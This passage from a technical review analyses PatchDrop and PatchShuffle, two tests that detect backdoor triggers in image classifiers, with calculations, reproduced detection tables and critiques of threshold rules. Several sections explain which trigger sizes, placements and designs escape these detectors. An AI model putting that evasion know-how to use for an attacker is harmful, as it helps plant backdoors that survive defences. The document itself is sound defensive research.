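If the trigger lies within one patch, each trial removes it with probability M/L. With L = 64 and M = 6, that is 9.4%, so 100 trials produce about 9 label changes. This count varies from image to image by about 3 in either direction because the draws are random.

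If the trigger needs k patches at once, it survives only when all M removed patches come from the other L − k. The chance of losing at least one needed patch is therefore

h = 1 − C(L − k, M) / C(L, M)

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things out of n. For k = 4, the same grid and the same M, this is

h = 1 − (58 · 57 · 56 · 55) / (64 · 63 · 62 · 61) = 33.2%

or about 33 label changes in 100 trials. For k = 2, it is 18.0%. (If an attacker puts copies of a trigger in several patches and any one copy is enough, the calculation runs in the opposite direction, and the trigger becomes very hard to remove.)

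A larger trigger is thus easier to detect, but its position also matters. A 16×16-pixel sticker in the corner of a 224×224 image lies inside one square of the 8×8 grid, so a random drop has a 9.4% chance of disrupting it. If the same sticker is centered where four squares meet and works only when whole, the chance rises to 33.2%. The defender can choose the grid but does not know where the sticker is.

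The assumption about needed patches is the weaker of the two. If a 32×32-pixel trigger sits in the corner of the image, the corner square of the grid covers 28×28 of its pixels, and the three neighboring squares cover only a strip four pixels wide along two sides. Losing the corner square almost certainly disables the trigger, but losing part of the strip may have no effect. The true rate at which random dropping disables this trigger is therefore between 9.4% and 33.2%, and narrowing that range requires an experiment on the model in question.

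The formula also predicts the attack success rate after patches are removed. If a one-patch trigger starts at a success rate of s, removing M of the L patches should leave about s · (1 − M/L). For the transformer on CIFAR-10, which starts at 98.5%, that means about 89% with 6 of the 64 patches gone and about 49% with half of them gone. The predicted rate falls linearly with M and does not depend on the architecture, because no network can respond to a trigger that is no longer in the image.

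### The arithmetic against measured attack success

Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) provide a good check on this arithmetic in their attack study, *DF-LoGiT*. They built a backdoor into DeiT-Small that activates when at least two of three small squares are present, each in a fixed place. They then removed patches on the 8×8 grid, filled the gaps with the data set's average color, and measured accuracy and attack success on ImageNet. Each trigger square was 16 pixels wide and lay inside one 28-pixel grid cell.

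When an image carries exactly two of the three squares, the backdoor needs both, so k = 2. Shen and colleagues approximate the chance that both survive as (1 − r)², where r is the share of patches removed. This treats the removals of the two squares as independent. The table uses the exact formula for sampling without replacement, which fits slightly better overall.

| Patches removed, out of 64 | Clean accuracy | Both squares survive (calculated) | Attack success (measured) |
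|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9% | 100% | 98.3% |
| 6 | 78.0% | 82.0% | 81.1% |
| 13 | 76.5% | 63.2% | 63.0% |
| 19 | 74.9% | 49.1% | 49.1% |
| 26 | 72.5% | 34.9% | 35.0% |
| 32 | 69.6% | 24.6% | 24.6% |

The agreement is within about one percentage point whenever patches are missing. PatchDrop therefore weakens this backdoor only when it happens to remove part of the trigger. The clean accuracy column also provides an independent measure of how well the transformer tolerates missing patches. Its accuracy fell by 9.3 points when half the picture was removed.

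This case is somewhat artificial, though, because Shen and colleagues wrote the rule directly into the model's weights, so that it responds to the squares and to little else. A backdoor learned from poisoned pictures may respond much less narrowly to its trigger, and the results of Doan and colleagues suggest that it does. They describe a significant fall in attack success on the transformer after only a slight loss of content. A one-patch trigger should lose a tenth of its success when a tenth of the picture is gone, which is hardly a significant fall.

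The simplest explanation for a faster fall in attack success is that the trigger covered more than one patch of the test grid. If the attack needs four patches intact, randomly dropping a tenth of the patches cuts its success by about a third. Doan and colleagues show the trigger as a square in the bottom right corner but do not state its size relative to the grid, so this explanation is possible but not certain.

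The blank squares may also weaken a trigger they do not cover. During poisoning, the model saw the trigger only in complete images. The tokens of the filled patches take up some of the attention that would otherwise go to the trigger. Deleting these tokens would instead give the trigger more weight, at least in the first layer. The same backdoor might therefore be easier to disrupt by filling patches than by deleting them. If so, part of PatchDrop's success comes from filling the dropped patches instead of deleting their tokens.

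Region size may also help explain why attack success fell faster on transformers than on convolutional networks, though not in the way Doan and colleagues suggested. If a transformer's evidence for the true class is spread over the whole picture, most of it remains when the trigger loses a few pixels, and it may outweigh even a slightly damaged trigger. If a convolutional network has lost most of its evidence for the true class because of the missing patches, a damaged trigger is more likely to prevail. This matters only when the trigger is partly damaged, since a fully removed trigger fails in both.

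Removing only patches away from the trigger and checking whether attack success still falls would settle much of this. If it does fall, the blank squares themselves are weakening the backdoor. If not, the whole decline comes from removing patches that contain the trigger, and the trigger's size and position would be enough to predict it. Shen and colleagues' table is close to this experiment for their own backdoor, and there only removing trigger patches lowered attack success.

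### How many patches to remove

Doan and colleagues varied the number of patches removed from the 8×8 grid, from a few to nearly all 64, and measured how well F_d separated triggered images from clean ones. They tested the vision transformers ViT and DeiT and the convolutional networks ResNet18 and VGG11 on all three data sets. Removing six patches, about 10% of the grid, gave consistently good results across the data sets, and the test worked better on the transformers than on the convolutional networks.

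It is not obvious that so small a number is best, since removing more patches removes the trigger more often. With 16 patches gone, a one-patch trigger disappears in 25% of trials instead of 9.4%, and on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB the transformer loses hardly any clean accuracy at that level. The case for a small M comes mainly from harder data. Clean accuracy fell more on TinyImageNet, and clean images that change their labels can cause false alarms. When nearly all patches are removed, every image changes its label and the count can't be used to detect triggers. Removing 10% therefore looks safe everywhere, though it may not be the best setting for any particular model. That it was enough also fits the idea that attack success falls faster than the one-patch calculation predicts.

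Accuracy curves can be misleading here because the detector counts label changes. An image the model misclassified from the start can switch to another wrong label, or to the right one, without lowering accuracy. If the model starts with accuracy a, the average share of label changes can exceed the loss in accuracy by as much as 2(1 − a). This bound is about 2 percentage points for the transformer on CIFAR-10, where the accuracy curve is a good guide to F_d, but 27 points on TinyImageNet, where the curve is of little use.

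In the ImageNet experiment of Shen and colleagues, removing six patches lowered clean accuracy by less than one point, but 9% of clean images changed their label more than six times in 20 trials. These images alone bring the average rate of label changes above 3%, and there must be others that changed less often. Naseer and colleagues offer one reason why some images are so unstable, which is that a tenth of the pixels can contain half of the important foreground information. Such an image behaves a little like one with a trigger, because removing a few patches can change its label.

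A one-patch trigger on this model would be hard to detect. In 20 trials it causes only about two label changes on average, and the chance that it causes more than six is about 0.2%. For a trigger that needs two patches, that chance is about 5% by calculation, and Shen and colleagues measured 6.2% for theirs. A defender who sets the threshold on F_d so that few clean images exceed it would therefore miss nearly all such triggers on ImageNet, if the backdoor fails only when a trigger patch is dropped. On a data set where clean images almost never change label, two changes in 20 trials could be suspicious.

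Running more trials makes a one-patch trigger less likely to escape removal in all of them. With T = 20, the trigger escapes removal in every trial 14% of the time, so even the strictest possible rule, flagging any image whose label flips once, would catch at most 86% of such images. With T = 100, that chance falls to about 1 in 19,000. More trials also give a more precise estimate of how often the label flips, but they do not change the underlying rate. If a clean image flips in 30% of trials and a triggered one in 9.4%, more trials will only confirm that the clean image looks more suspicious.

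Doan and colleagues also noticed that when patches were missing, the poisoned models' predictions varied more for triggered images than for clean ones. One would expect this if some trials remove the trigger and others leave it intact, because the label then switches between the target class and whatever class the model predicts from the rest of the image. A single trial may give the target class, the true class or a third one, so repeated trials are needed to reveal the difference between triggered and clean images.

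### Triggers that are everywhere

PatchDrop does not work well against image-wide triggers, because removing six of 64 patches leaves a reflection or a warp in most of the other 58. Doan and colleagues found no consistent difference between vision transformers and convolutional networks when they applied PatchDrop to such attacks, although the transformers kept more of both their clean accuracy and their attack success. A transformer therefore tends to give both triggered and clean images the same labels as before, and F_d is low for both.

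## PatchShuffle: random reordering of patches as a test for image-wide triggers

The counting in the previous section assumed that a backdoor fails if it loses any patch it needs. For a reflection or warp trigger, it is more realistic to assume that every patch carries a weak trace of the trigger and that the model sums these traces.

Suppose each patch of a triggered image adds evidence for the target class, with mean d and random variation σ from the underlying picture. Over n patches the evidence adds up to nd, while the variation grows only to √n · σ, so the trigger stands out by a factor of √n · d/σ. If d is half of σ, the trigger is too weak to notice in a single patch, but over 64 patches the factor is 4. Dropping any six patches lowers it to 3.8. Dropping half of them lowers it to 2.8, but by then the model's predictions for clean images on harder data sets also start to change. Triggered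 and clean images therefore respond similarly, holding up under light dropping and suffering under heavy dropping.

PatchShuffle removes nothing and destroys the arrangement of the picture instead.

### The procedure and its reversed sign

The defender cuts the image x into a grid of l × l equal squares, puts them back in random order and classifies the result. It helps to call these squares pieces, because they need not coincide with the patches into which the model cuts its input. After T trials, each with a new random order, the flip count is

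F_s(x) = Σₜ 1[F(Sₜ(x)) ≠ F(x)], t = 1, …, T

where Sₜ(x) is the image as shuffled in trial t.

Shuffling keeps every pixel and leaves every piece upright, but it destroys almost all of the arrangement. Two neighboring pieces stay side by side in the right order only by chance, and the expected number of such pairs on an l×l grid is 2(l − 1)/(l + 1). That is 1.6 of the 112 pairs on an 8×8 grid and 1.7 of the 364 pairs on a 14×14 grid, and it never reaches two. A fine grid therefore hardly scrambles the order more thoroughly than a coarse one, but it leaves less of the picture inside each piece.

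The count F_s is interpreted in the opposite way from F_d. An image is suspicious if its label changes too rarely, because shuffling usually changes the label of a clean image but not of one with an image-wide trigger. Applying the PatchDrop rule to F_s would flag clean images and miss triggered ones.

| Test | Clean image | Triggered image | Suspicious count |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchDrop, local trigger | mostly keeps its label | often loses the target label | high |
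| PatchShuffle, image-wide trigger | often loses its label | mostly keeps the target label | low |

The defender uses clean images to set the threshold for how rarely an image's label must change before PatchShuffle flags it. False alarms come from clean images whose label rarely changes under shuffling, such as a close-up of a patterned surface, which looks much the same with its patches in any order. PatchDrop instead gives false alarms on clean images whose label depends on one small detail.

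If a model labeled shuffled images uniformly at random, a clean image would keep its label in one trial out of ten on CIFAR-10 and one out of 200 on TinyImageNet. If it instead assigned most shuffled images to one class, clean images from that class would rarely change label, and the test would flag many of them.

### Clean accuracy and attack success under shuffling

Doan and colleagues measured the effect of shuffling on models backdoored with ReFool, which hides its trigger in a faint reflection. They shuffled the test images in pieces of various sizes. Across these sizes, the vision transformer's clean accuracy dropped strongly while the attack success rate dropped only slightly. On convolutional networks, the gap between the two was smaller.

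A gap can shrink because clean accuracy holds up or because the attack fails, and a failed attack seems more likely here. In experiments by Naseer and colleagues, convolutional networks lost more clean accuracy under shuffling than transformers did. If that was also true of the backdoored networks, and the trigger had still worked equally well in both architectures, the convolutional networks would have shown the wider gap.

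False edges may cause the damage to the trigger in a convolutional network, because the contrast at a cut is usually much stronger than that of a faint reflection. With pieces 16 pixels wide, every pixel is within eight pixels of a cut, so after a few layers the false edges affect the features everywhere.

As under PatchDrop, high attack success after shuffling does not prove that the trigger is causing it, because the model might give the target label to shuffled images in general. This would make little difference to the detector. Shuffling would change the labels of clean images to the target label, so F_s would be high for them and low for triggered images. Only clean images that belong to the target class would cause false alarms.

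### Evidence inside single patches

Doan and colleagues explain the survival of the trigger by spatial invariance, meaning that the backdoor responds to the trigger's content wherever in the picture it lies. The first step of a vision transformer shows how this is possible. The model computes each token by multiplying the pixels xᵢ of a patch by a learned matrix W. A reflection adds some pixel values rᵢ to the patch, so the product becomes

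W(xᵢ + rᵢ) = Wxᵢ + Wrᵢ

The trigger therefore adds its own vector Wrᵢ to the token. Shuffling whole patches moves this sum to another place and gives it a different position embedding, but does not change the sum itself. Shuffling also leaves unchanged any evidence that the model draws from single patches and adds up.

The model's preference for its original label comes partly from the content of single patches and partly from their arrangement. Shuffling preserves the content but randomizes the arrangement, so the label survives if the content alone favors it clearly enough. Recognizing a traffic sign depends heavily on arrangement, since several signs share the same red, white and black. The label of a triggered image depends on arrangement very little if every patch contains a trace of the trigger. This separation is only approximate, because attention combines content and position from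 the first layer on.

ReFool pushes a model toward the first kind of evidence. Liu and colleagues selected 200 reflection pictures from a public photo collection and added a random one to each image they altered. A model could memorize all 200, but it is probably easier to learn what they have in common. The reflections add light, are often blurred, and some appear twice, as in thick glass, with the copies 3 to 8 pixels apart. That shift fits inside a 16-pixel patch, so the doubling is visible within a single token, at least if the attacker adds the reflection at the model's input resolution.

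Qin and colleagues found some evidence, in models without backdoors, that the features that survive shuffling are mainly textures. They trained vision transformers only on images with shuffled, rotated or replaced patches, then tested them on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Among the images that a model assigned to one of these two classes, the share it assigned by texture was 4.9 to 31.1 percentage points higher than for a normally trained model. A reflection works much like a texture because it changes the look of the whole surface but leaves the objects in place.

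### Triggers that depend on arrangement

If this explanation is right, a trigger can cover the whole image and still escape PatchShuffle. For example, a trigger could make the image very slightly brighter from left to right. Each patch would look ordinary by itself, and the pattern would show only when patches at known positions are compared. Shuffling would scatter the lighter and darker patches and disable the backdoor, so the label would change in most trials and the triggered image would get the same high count as a clean one.

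WaNet's warp seems to be a trigger of this kind. Nguyen and Tran build it from random shifts at only 4×4 control points. In an image 224 pixels wide, these points are several patches apart, so the warp shifts the contents of each patch slightly and almost uniformly, and a patch of fur still looks like ordinary fur. The only local trace is a faint blur, because the warp computes many pixel values at positions between the original pixels by averaging the neighboring ones.

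But a model may not learn the warp as the attacker intended. The models Nguyen and Tran trained without their "noise mode" relied on pixel artifacts instead, which should survive shuffling.

The noise mode removes this shortcut but may open another. Its disturbed warps, which the model learns to ignore, add an independent random shift to the original field M at each pixel. The true warp is smooth and the disturbed ones are jagged. This difference is visible within a single patch, so the model can still tell them apart without learning the layout of M. In a later test, reported in *PASTA* (2026), the warp still produced the target class for 83.2% of images after shuffling, which is consistent with a mostly local signal. It is therefore hard to predict from a trigger's design whether PatchShuffle will detect it, because that depends on which features of the trigger the model has learned to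 use.

### How finely to shuffle

PatchShuffle works only if shuffling changes a model's predictions on clean images, yet vision transformers tolerate shuffling better than convolutional networks do. The size and number of the pieces explain much of this conflict. In tests by Burgert and colleagues, the transformers that kept most of their accuracy were given images cut into only nine or 36 pieces. When a 224-pixel image is cut into nine pieces, each is about 75 pixels wide, large enough to show a dog's whole head, and the models only had to sort images into 16 broad categories.

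Qin and colleagues shuffled more finely and tested on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Their vision transformer, which takes 384×384-pixel images, classified 84.1% of intact images correctly. Accuracy fell to 57.8% with 144 shuffled pieces of 32×32 pixels, and to 32.9% with 256 pieces of 24×24 pixels. A comparable convolutional network got 9.2%. The transformer is still far better than chance, but a detector only needs clean images to fail clearly more often than triggered ones.

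Going from 32 to 24 pixels makes the pieces smaller and also misaligns them with the model's 16-pixel patches, so many tokens now contain parts of two or more pieces. Alignment by itself seems to matter a great deal, because Naseer and colleagues found that accuracy peaked when the pieces were exactly the model's own patches.

The most practical finding of Doan and colleagues is that PatchShuffle separated triggered images from clean ones best when the pieces were about the size of the model's own patches. This seems odd at first, because clean images should hold up unusually well at that size. The trigger probably benefits even more from alignment than clean images do. When the pieces align with the model's patches, every token keeps its trace of the trigger intact, so a trigger that works through these traces loses almost nothing. A clean image also keeps its local content, but it still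 loses its arrangement.

Both larger and smaller pieces narrow the gap. Pieces much larger than the patches leave whole parts of objects intact, so more clean images keep their labels. Shuffling pieces smaller than the patches mixes unrelated content inside every token, which damages the trigger as well as the rest of the image.

PatchShuffle should also work better on models with smaller patches, provided that the trigger's trace still fits into one patch. When Naseer and colleagues trained versions of a small DeiT model with smaller patches, the models became more sensitive to shuffling and less accurate on intact images. A smaller patch contains less of an object, so the model has less to recognize once the patches are shuffled.

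Low resolution is probably another reason why clean images failed so readily for Doan and colleagues. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide and are usually enlarged sevenfold for a vision transformer built for 224-pixel images, so a 16-pixel patch covers little more than two original pixels in each direction. For TinyImageNet, whose images are 64 pixels wide, it covers between four and five. Such a patch shows a color or a bit of an edge, but hardly any fur or feathers. If the attacker adds the reflection after the enlargement, the trigger keeps its fine detail while the image has none, which favors the defender.

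Full-size photographs have much more detail in each patch, so the test should work less well on them. *PASTA* tested backdoored vision transformers on a subset of ImageNet and found that clean accuracy after shuffling was still between 61% and 73%. It shuffled randomly selected pairs of patches, which may scramble an image less thoroughly than a full reordering, so accuracy after a full reordering could be somewhat lower.

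Average accuracy also doesn't show how label changes are spread across images, which the detector depends on. With 32-pixel pieces, Qin and colleagues measured a fall in accuracy from 84.1% to 57.8%. This means that between 26% and 58% of clean labels change in an average trial, or an average of about 5 to 12 changes per image over 20 trials. If every image had a 26% chance of changing label in each trial, only about one clean image in 400 would keep its label through all 20, and a triggered image whose label never changed would stand out.

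At the other extreme, the same 57.8% of images could keep their correct label in every trial while the rest lose it. More than half of all clean images would then have a count of zero, and no threshold could separate them from triggered ones. Running more trials helps in the first case but not in the second. The real behavior must lie somewhere in between, but if clean images keep their labels because of texture, they should differ a lot in how often they do so. A magpie's black and white plumage stays recognizable in nearly any patch order, while a traffic sign or a piece of furniture does not.

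A defender who can retrain the model might reduce this problem. When Qin and colleagues penalized confident answers to scrambled pictures during training, accuracy on such pictures fell close to chance, as PatchShuffle requires, and accuracy on intact ones did not drop. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, applying the penalty only during fine-tuning was enough, and accuracy on intact pictures rose from 91.8% to 92.6%. Their models had no backdoors, however, and a backdoored model might learn from such training to give low-confidence answers to every scrambled picture, including those with a trigger. F_s would then be high for pictures with and without the trigger.

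## Combining the two tests: thresholds, cost and reported detection rates

Doan and colleagues run both PatchDrop and PatchShuffle on every input because the defender does not know which kind of trigger to expect. They flag an input if either flip count is unusual for the model, using a small set of clean images to determine what is usual.

### The algorithm

The defender prepares the thresholds once for each model:

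1. Take K clean images, for example from a validation set. Doan and colleagues used fewer than 1,000 on each data set.
2. Run T trials of PatchDrop and T trials of PatchShuffle on each image, and record F_d and F_s.
3. Set k_d to the 90th percentile of the K values of F_d, and k_s to the 10th percentile of the K values of F_s.

The defender then runs the same 2T trials on every new image x and flags it if

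F_d(x) > k_d or F_s(x) < k_s

Both inequalities are strict, so an image whose count equals the threshold passes. Many images can have exactly that count, because counts are whole numbers from 0 to T.

Doan and colleagues compare their method to an anomaly detector, because it treats a count as suspicious only when few clean images have a similar one. They suggest that more sophisticated anomaly detection could catch more triggers without more false alarms, but leave that to others.

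In a hypothetical example, a defender runs 20 trials of each test on 500 clean images. In ascending order, the 450th drop count is 1 and the 50th shuffle count is 8, so k_d = 1 and k_s = 8. The model then classifies a new clean picture of a frog as "frog" in all 20 PatchDrop trials and as something else in 14 of the 20 PatchShuffle trials. The picture passes because its drop count of 0 is not above 1 and its shuffle count of 14 is not below 8.

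Now suppose the same frog picture has a small square in the corner, and the backdoored model classifies it as "airplane". If PatchDrop happens to remove the square in three trials and the prediction changes to "frog" each time, F_d is 3, which is above 1, so the defender flags the picture. If the model reacts to the square anywhere in the picture, F_s is low under PatchShuffle and the second condition holds as well. If it reacts only to a square in the corner, F_s is high and detection depends on PatchDrop alone.

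Dropping six of 64 patches in each of 20 trials removes a one-patch trigger about twice on average, so three removals is a little lucky. The chance of catching such a picture falls from 86% when k_d is 0 to 57% when it is 1 and 29% when it is 2.

### Cost

Each input needs one ordinary classification plus 2T extra ones, so with T = 20 the model runs 41 times instead of once. Setting the thresholds on K images takes K(2T + 1) classifications, or 20,500 for 500 images, and the defender has to repeat this whenever the model changes.

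Doan and colleagues do not state the value of T, and the paper's AAAI page lists neither code nor a supplement. Timings by Huang and colleagues give a rough idea of how long the method takes. On a small vision transformer, their version of the combined test took 0.67 seconds per image, while their own detector, which only reads the attention weights from one ordinary run of the model, took 0.012 seconds. The combined test took 51 to 54 times as long on all three classifiers they timed. If the disturbed copies went through the model one at a time, that ratio would imply about 25 trials of each test. A graphics processor can handle many copies at once, which shortens the delay but does not reduce the computation.

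The algorithm always completes all the trials, but it doesn't have to. Once F_d exceeds k_d, the defender can flag the image and stop. Once F_s reaches k_s, PatchShuffle can no longer flag the image, so the remaining shuffles are unnecessary. The clean frog image would reach k_s = 8 after 11 or 12 shuffles. PatchDrop can't stop early in this way on clean images, because their counts could still exceed the threshold until close to the end.

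### Reported detection rates

Doan and colleagues tested the detector on models backdoored with BadNets, which uses a local trigger, and ReFool, which uses a reflection. Each table entry gives the detection rate, then the false-alarm rate, in percent. The false-alarm rate is 100 minus what they call the "true negative rate".

| Attack, data set | ViT | DeiT | VGG11 | ResNet18 | BiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
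| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 90.08 / 0.52 | 91.88 / 3.82 | 88.12 / 37.12 | 88.80 / 10.67 | 90.00 / 12.28 |
| BadNets, GTSRB | 94.89 / 1.22 | 93.62 / 2.34 | 20.15 / 19.30 | 93.80 / 10.01 | 93.89 / 7.09 |
| BadNets, TinyImageNet | 95.80 / 35.25 | 95.80 / 35.27 | 81.30 / 79.49 | 99.00 / 43.52 | 98.60 / 57.36 |
| ReFool, CIFAR-10 | 90.00 / 16.80 | 66.80 / 18.50 | 18.00 / 17.20 | 48.90 / 10.70 | 79.10 / 33.10 |
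| ReFool, GTSRB | 84.10 / 4.40 | 83.60 / 6.40 | 80.00 / 1.50 | 80.20 / 3.40 | 83.30 / 7.90 |
| ReFool, TinyImageNet | 90.90 / 12.30 | 85.30 / 15.00 | 69.90 / 2.90 | 12.00 / 4.00 | 5.10 / 1.10 |

The figure caption reverses the definition of the true negative rate, but the reversed definition cannot apply to these results. If it did, the detector would flag 99.48% of clean CIFAR-10 images on ViT under BadNets, more than the 90.08% of triggered images it flags.

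A detector that flags images at random has equal detection and false-alarm rates, so the difference between the two is a fair measure of how much better than chance a detector does. ViT has the largest difference in all six rows, between 61 and 94 percentage points. VGG11 is at chance for BadNets on GTSRB and TinyImageNet and for ReFool on CIFAR-10.

The transformers do better than the convolutional networks for a different reason in each attack. Under BadNets, ResNet18 and BiT catch about as many triggered images as the transformers do but flag more clean ones, as expected of networks that handle missing patches poorly. Under ReFool on TinyImageNet, the convolutional networks raise few false alarms, but ResNet18 catches only 12% of triggered images and BiT only 5.1%.

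The results don't fully support the paper's conclusion that the defense is consistently more effective on transformers. For ReFool on GTSRB, all five models are within five points of each other, and VGG11 does slightly better than DeiT. On CIFAR-10, DeiT beats BiT by only about two points.

### Checking the tables against the rule

Doan and colleagues write that under the BadNets attack the defense wrongly flags clean images less than 3% of the time on transformers and more than 10% of the time on convolutional networks. But in their table, only three of the six transformer entries are below 3%, and the two for TinyImageNet are above 35%. The convolutional network BiT is at 7% on GTSRB, below the stated 10%.

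The 35% is also hard to reconcile with the algorithm. By the definition of a percentile, at most 10% of the clean images used for calibration have F_d above k_d, and at most 10% have F_s below k_s, so the two conditions together flag at most 20%. New clean images of the same kind should be flagged at almost the same rate, since with 1,000 calibration images the sampling error is only about one percentage point for each threshold. Yet seven of the 30 entries in the table are above 20%, and VGG11 on TinyImageNet reaches 79%.

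Calibration images that differ from the test images could cause this. If the calibration images came from the training set, for instance, the model might be more certain about them, so their labels would rarely change and k_d would be too low for new images. Doan and colleagues say that clean images are easy to get from a held-out validation set, which makes this explanation less likely.

On CIFAR-10, ViT has a false-alarm rate of 0.52% under BadNets and 16.80% under ReFool. If the defense ran both tests for each attack, these rates should be similar, because the clean test images are the same and the models differ mainly in the planted backdoor. The gap suggests instead that each set of results comes from only one test, PatchDrop for BadNets and PatchShuffle for ReFool.

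The BadNets results are also consistent with k_d = 0 throughout. The false-alarm rate would then be the share of clean images that change their label at least once. That share would be tiny for a transformer on CIFAR-10, about a third on TinyImageNet, and very high for VGG11, which misclassifies 38% of TinyImageNet images even with no patches dropped. Doan and colleagues use k_d = 0 in their second experiment. On CIFAR-10, the percentile rule would also give 0 for ViT, since hardly any clean image changes its label.

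This is a guess, and it leaves the ReFool results unexplained. If PatchShuffle ran alone, it should have flagged no more than about 10% of clean images, but the rates for the transformers on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are 12% to 19%. Those rates fit better if both tests were running. No single reading of the published rule produces both sets of numbers. The detection rates are therefore better evidence that triggered and clean images respond differently than they are a guide to the results a defender will get by following the algorithm.

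Later implementations have false-alarm rates closer to those expected from the thresholds. Huang and colleagues measured rates between 17% and 27% over eight attacks, with an average of 21%, as one would expect if both conditions are active and rarely flag the same clean image. *PASTA* reports an average of 9.79% with the 90th and 10th percentiles, about half that rate, as if only one condition ever flagged clean images.

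### When a threshold stops working

A threshold can fail even if the defender applies the rule correctly. As the number of trials T grows, F_d/T and F_s/T approach fixed flip rates for each image. PatchDrop then detects a triggered image only if the image's flip rate is higher than that of 90% of clean images, and PatchShuffle detects it only if the flip rate is lower than that of 90% of clean images.

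PatchShuffle fails when more than 10% of clean images never change their label. Suppose 60 of 500 clean images keep their label in every shuffle. The 50th lowest count is then 0, so k_s = 0, and the defender flags an image only if F_s is below 0. F_s is a count and cannot be negative, so this test flags no images, not even a triggered image that keeps the target label in every shuffle.

Something like this probably happened in the *PASTA* experiments. One of the attacks, DBIA, uses a conspicuous 48×48-pixel trigger designed to draw the model's attention. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it still produced the target class for 99.6% of images after shuffling. PatchShuffle is supposed to catch this behavior, but the detector caught none of the triggered images. If images change label in an average of 0.4% of trials, at least 60% of them never change in 100 trials. Any k_s of 1 or more would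 have caught those images, so k_s was almost certainly 0. This would also explain why the false-alarm rate was about 10% rather than 20%.

Flagging images with F_s ≤ k_s instead would not solve the problem. It would catch the triggered images that never change their label, but also every clean image that never does, which is 12% of clean images in the 60-image example. No PatchShuffle threshold can catch any triggered images with a lower false positive rate, because both groups have F_s = 0.

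PatchDrop fails in the opposite way, when too many clean images change their label often. In the ImageNet experiment of Shen and colleagues, the rule set k_d to 6 for 20 trials, and images with their two-square trigger rarely changed label more than 6 times. If more than 10% of clean images change their label in every trial, k_d equals T and PatchDrop cannot flag any image.

The threshold in their experiment hardly worked. The detector flagged 9.04% of clean images, and flagging triggered ones lowered the attack success rate only from 98.3% to 93.1%. Clean accuracy fell from 78.88% to 76.07%. Shen and colleagues describe 76.07% as accuracy on the images that passed, but that is impossible, because the detector would have had to remove more correctly classified images than it flagged in total. The figure must count flagged images as errors, which means that only about 2.8 points of the 9.04%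 were images the model had classified correctly. PatchDrop's false alarms thus seem to fall mostly on images the model misclassifies anyway, so they do less harm than their number suggests.

Stricter percentiles don't solve this. With the 99th and 1st percentiles, the false alarm rate on similar data would be at most about 2%, but k_s would be 0 as soon as more than 1% of clean images kept their label in every shuffle. k_d would also rise or stay the same, so PatchDrop would catch the same number of triggers or fewer.

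The percentile rule can also flag up to a fifth of all inputs to a model without a backdoor, because the thresholds adapt to the model's behavior on clean images. Doan and colleagues expect only a very small fraction to be wrongly flagged in this case. A defender therefore can't conclude from frequent alarms that a downloaded model has a backdoor, and would have to inspect the flagged images to find out.

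### Cleaning a poisoned training set

Defenders who train a model on data they do not trust can also use the detector to filter that data. Doan and colleagues assume that such a defender has no clean images, so percentiles are not available. The defender first trains a model on the suspicious data for 50 epochs (passes through the training set), which is enough for the model to learn any backdoor. The defender then runs the detector on the training images, removes all flagged images, and trains again on the rest.

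The table lists clean accuracy, then attack success rate, both in percent, after retraining on data poisoned with BadNets. Results were worse for VGG11 than for the other two convolutional networks.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 98.94 / 10.01 | 98.38 / 0.48 | 85.57 / 0.51 |
| DeiT | 98.74 / 9.96 | 97.98 / 0.47 | 88.77 / 0.50 |
| ResNet18 | 92.30 / 15.77 | 96.58 / 0.46 | 64.79 / 0.55 |
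| BiT | 97.10 / 10.39 | 96.89 / 0.48 | 72.34 / 0.52 |

An attack success rate of 10% on CIFAR-10 probably means that no backdoor is left, because the test likely included images that already belonged to the target class. A model without a backdoor correctly gives these images the target label, and they make up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images and a 200th of those in TinyImageNet. Doan and colleagues instead describe such rates as close to random guessing, but a model with 98.94% clean accuracy does not guess, and random guessing among the 43 classes of GTSRB would give 2.3%, not 0.48%. Judged against the share of target-class images, only ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 still shows a trace of the attack.

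The filtering barely affected the transformers' accuracy. ViT went from 98.93% to 98.94% on CIFAR-10 and lost less than one point on TinyImageNet. BiT, a convolutional network, dropped from 80.99% to 72.34% on TinyImageNet. Doan and colleagues attribute the convolutional networks' losses to the detector removing many clean images along with the poisoned ones.

The thresholds reported for this experiment, k_d = 0 and k_s = T, cannot have produced these results if both tests were running. With k_d = 0, the detector removes every image whose label changes in even one PatchDrop trial. With k_s = T, it also removes every image that keeps its label in even one PatchShuffle trial. To survive, a clean image would have to keep its label in every PatchDrop trial and lose it in every PatchShuffle trial. In the most favorable case one could reasonably hope for, the model would label shuffled CIFAR-10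 images at random. Each image would then have a one in ten chance of keeping its label in any given trial, and a 12% chance of losing it in all 20. The detector would therefore remove at least 88% of the clean training images, and even more if the model tolerated shuffling at all.

Retraining on so little remaining data would be unlikely to leave clean accuracy unchanged. Doan and colleagues most likely filtered with PatchDrop alone, which is the right test for BadNets. The value k_s = T may be a mistake, since turning PatchShuffle off requires k_s = 0.

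The near-perfect removal of the backdoor is also a little surprising. Suppose 2,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images carried the trigger, which is consistent with the paper's figure of less than 10%. If the filter caught 90% of them, as the detector did on the ViT test images, about 250 would remain, or 0.5% of the data. Subramanya and colleagues planted a backdoor that worked on 69.6% of images by poisoning a tenth of that share, so 250 images should be enough to plant this one again. The filter must have caught far more than 90% of the poisoned training images, perhaps because a model responds more sharply to images it has trained on, or because Doan and colleagues used more trials. They do not report the detection rate on the training set.

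They also report this experiment only for the local trigger. For ReFool, the filter would have to rely on PatchShuffle, and without clean images the defender has no simple way to choose k_s. Zero label changes is a natural standard for a clean image under PatchDrop, at least on easy data, but the number to expect under PatchShuffle depends on the model, the data and the size of the pieces.

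## What later tests of the detector found

Doan and colleagues caught at least 90% of images with a local trigger on both vision transformers they tested. Between 2023 and 2026, four other groups tried the detector, or only its PatchDrop half, mostly on local triggers. Three of them were presenting new attacks. Two of these found that PatchDrop did no better than chance on ImageNet, and the third ran both halves on four data sets and got an average close to chance. The fourth group was presenting a rival detector and found that Doan and colleagues' method caught between 87% and 91% of triggered images.

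### An optimized trigger on ImageNet

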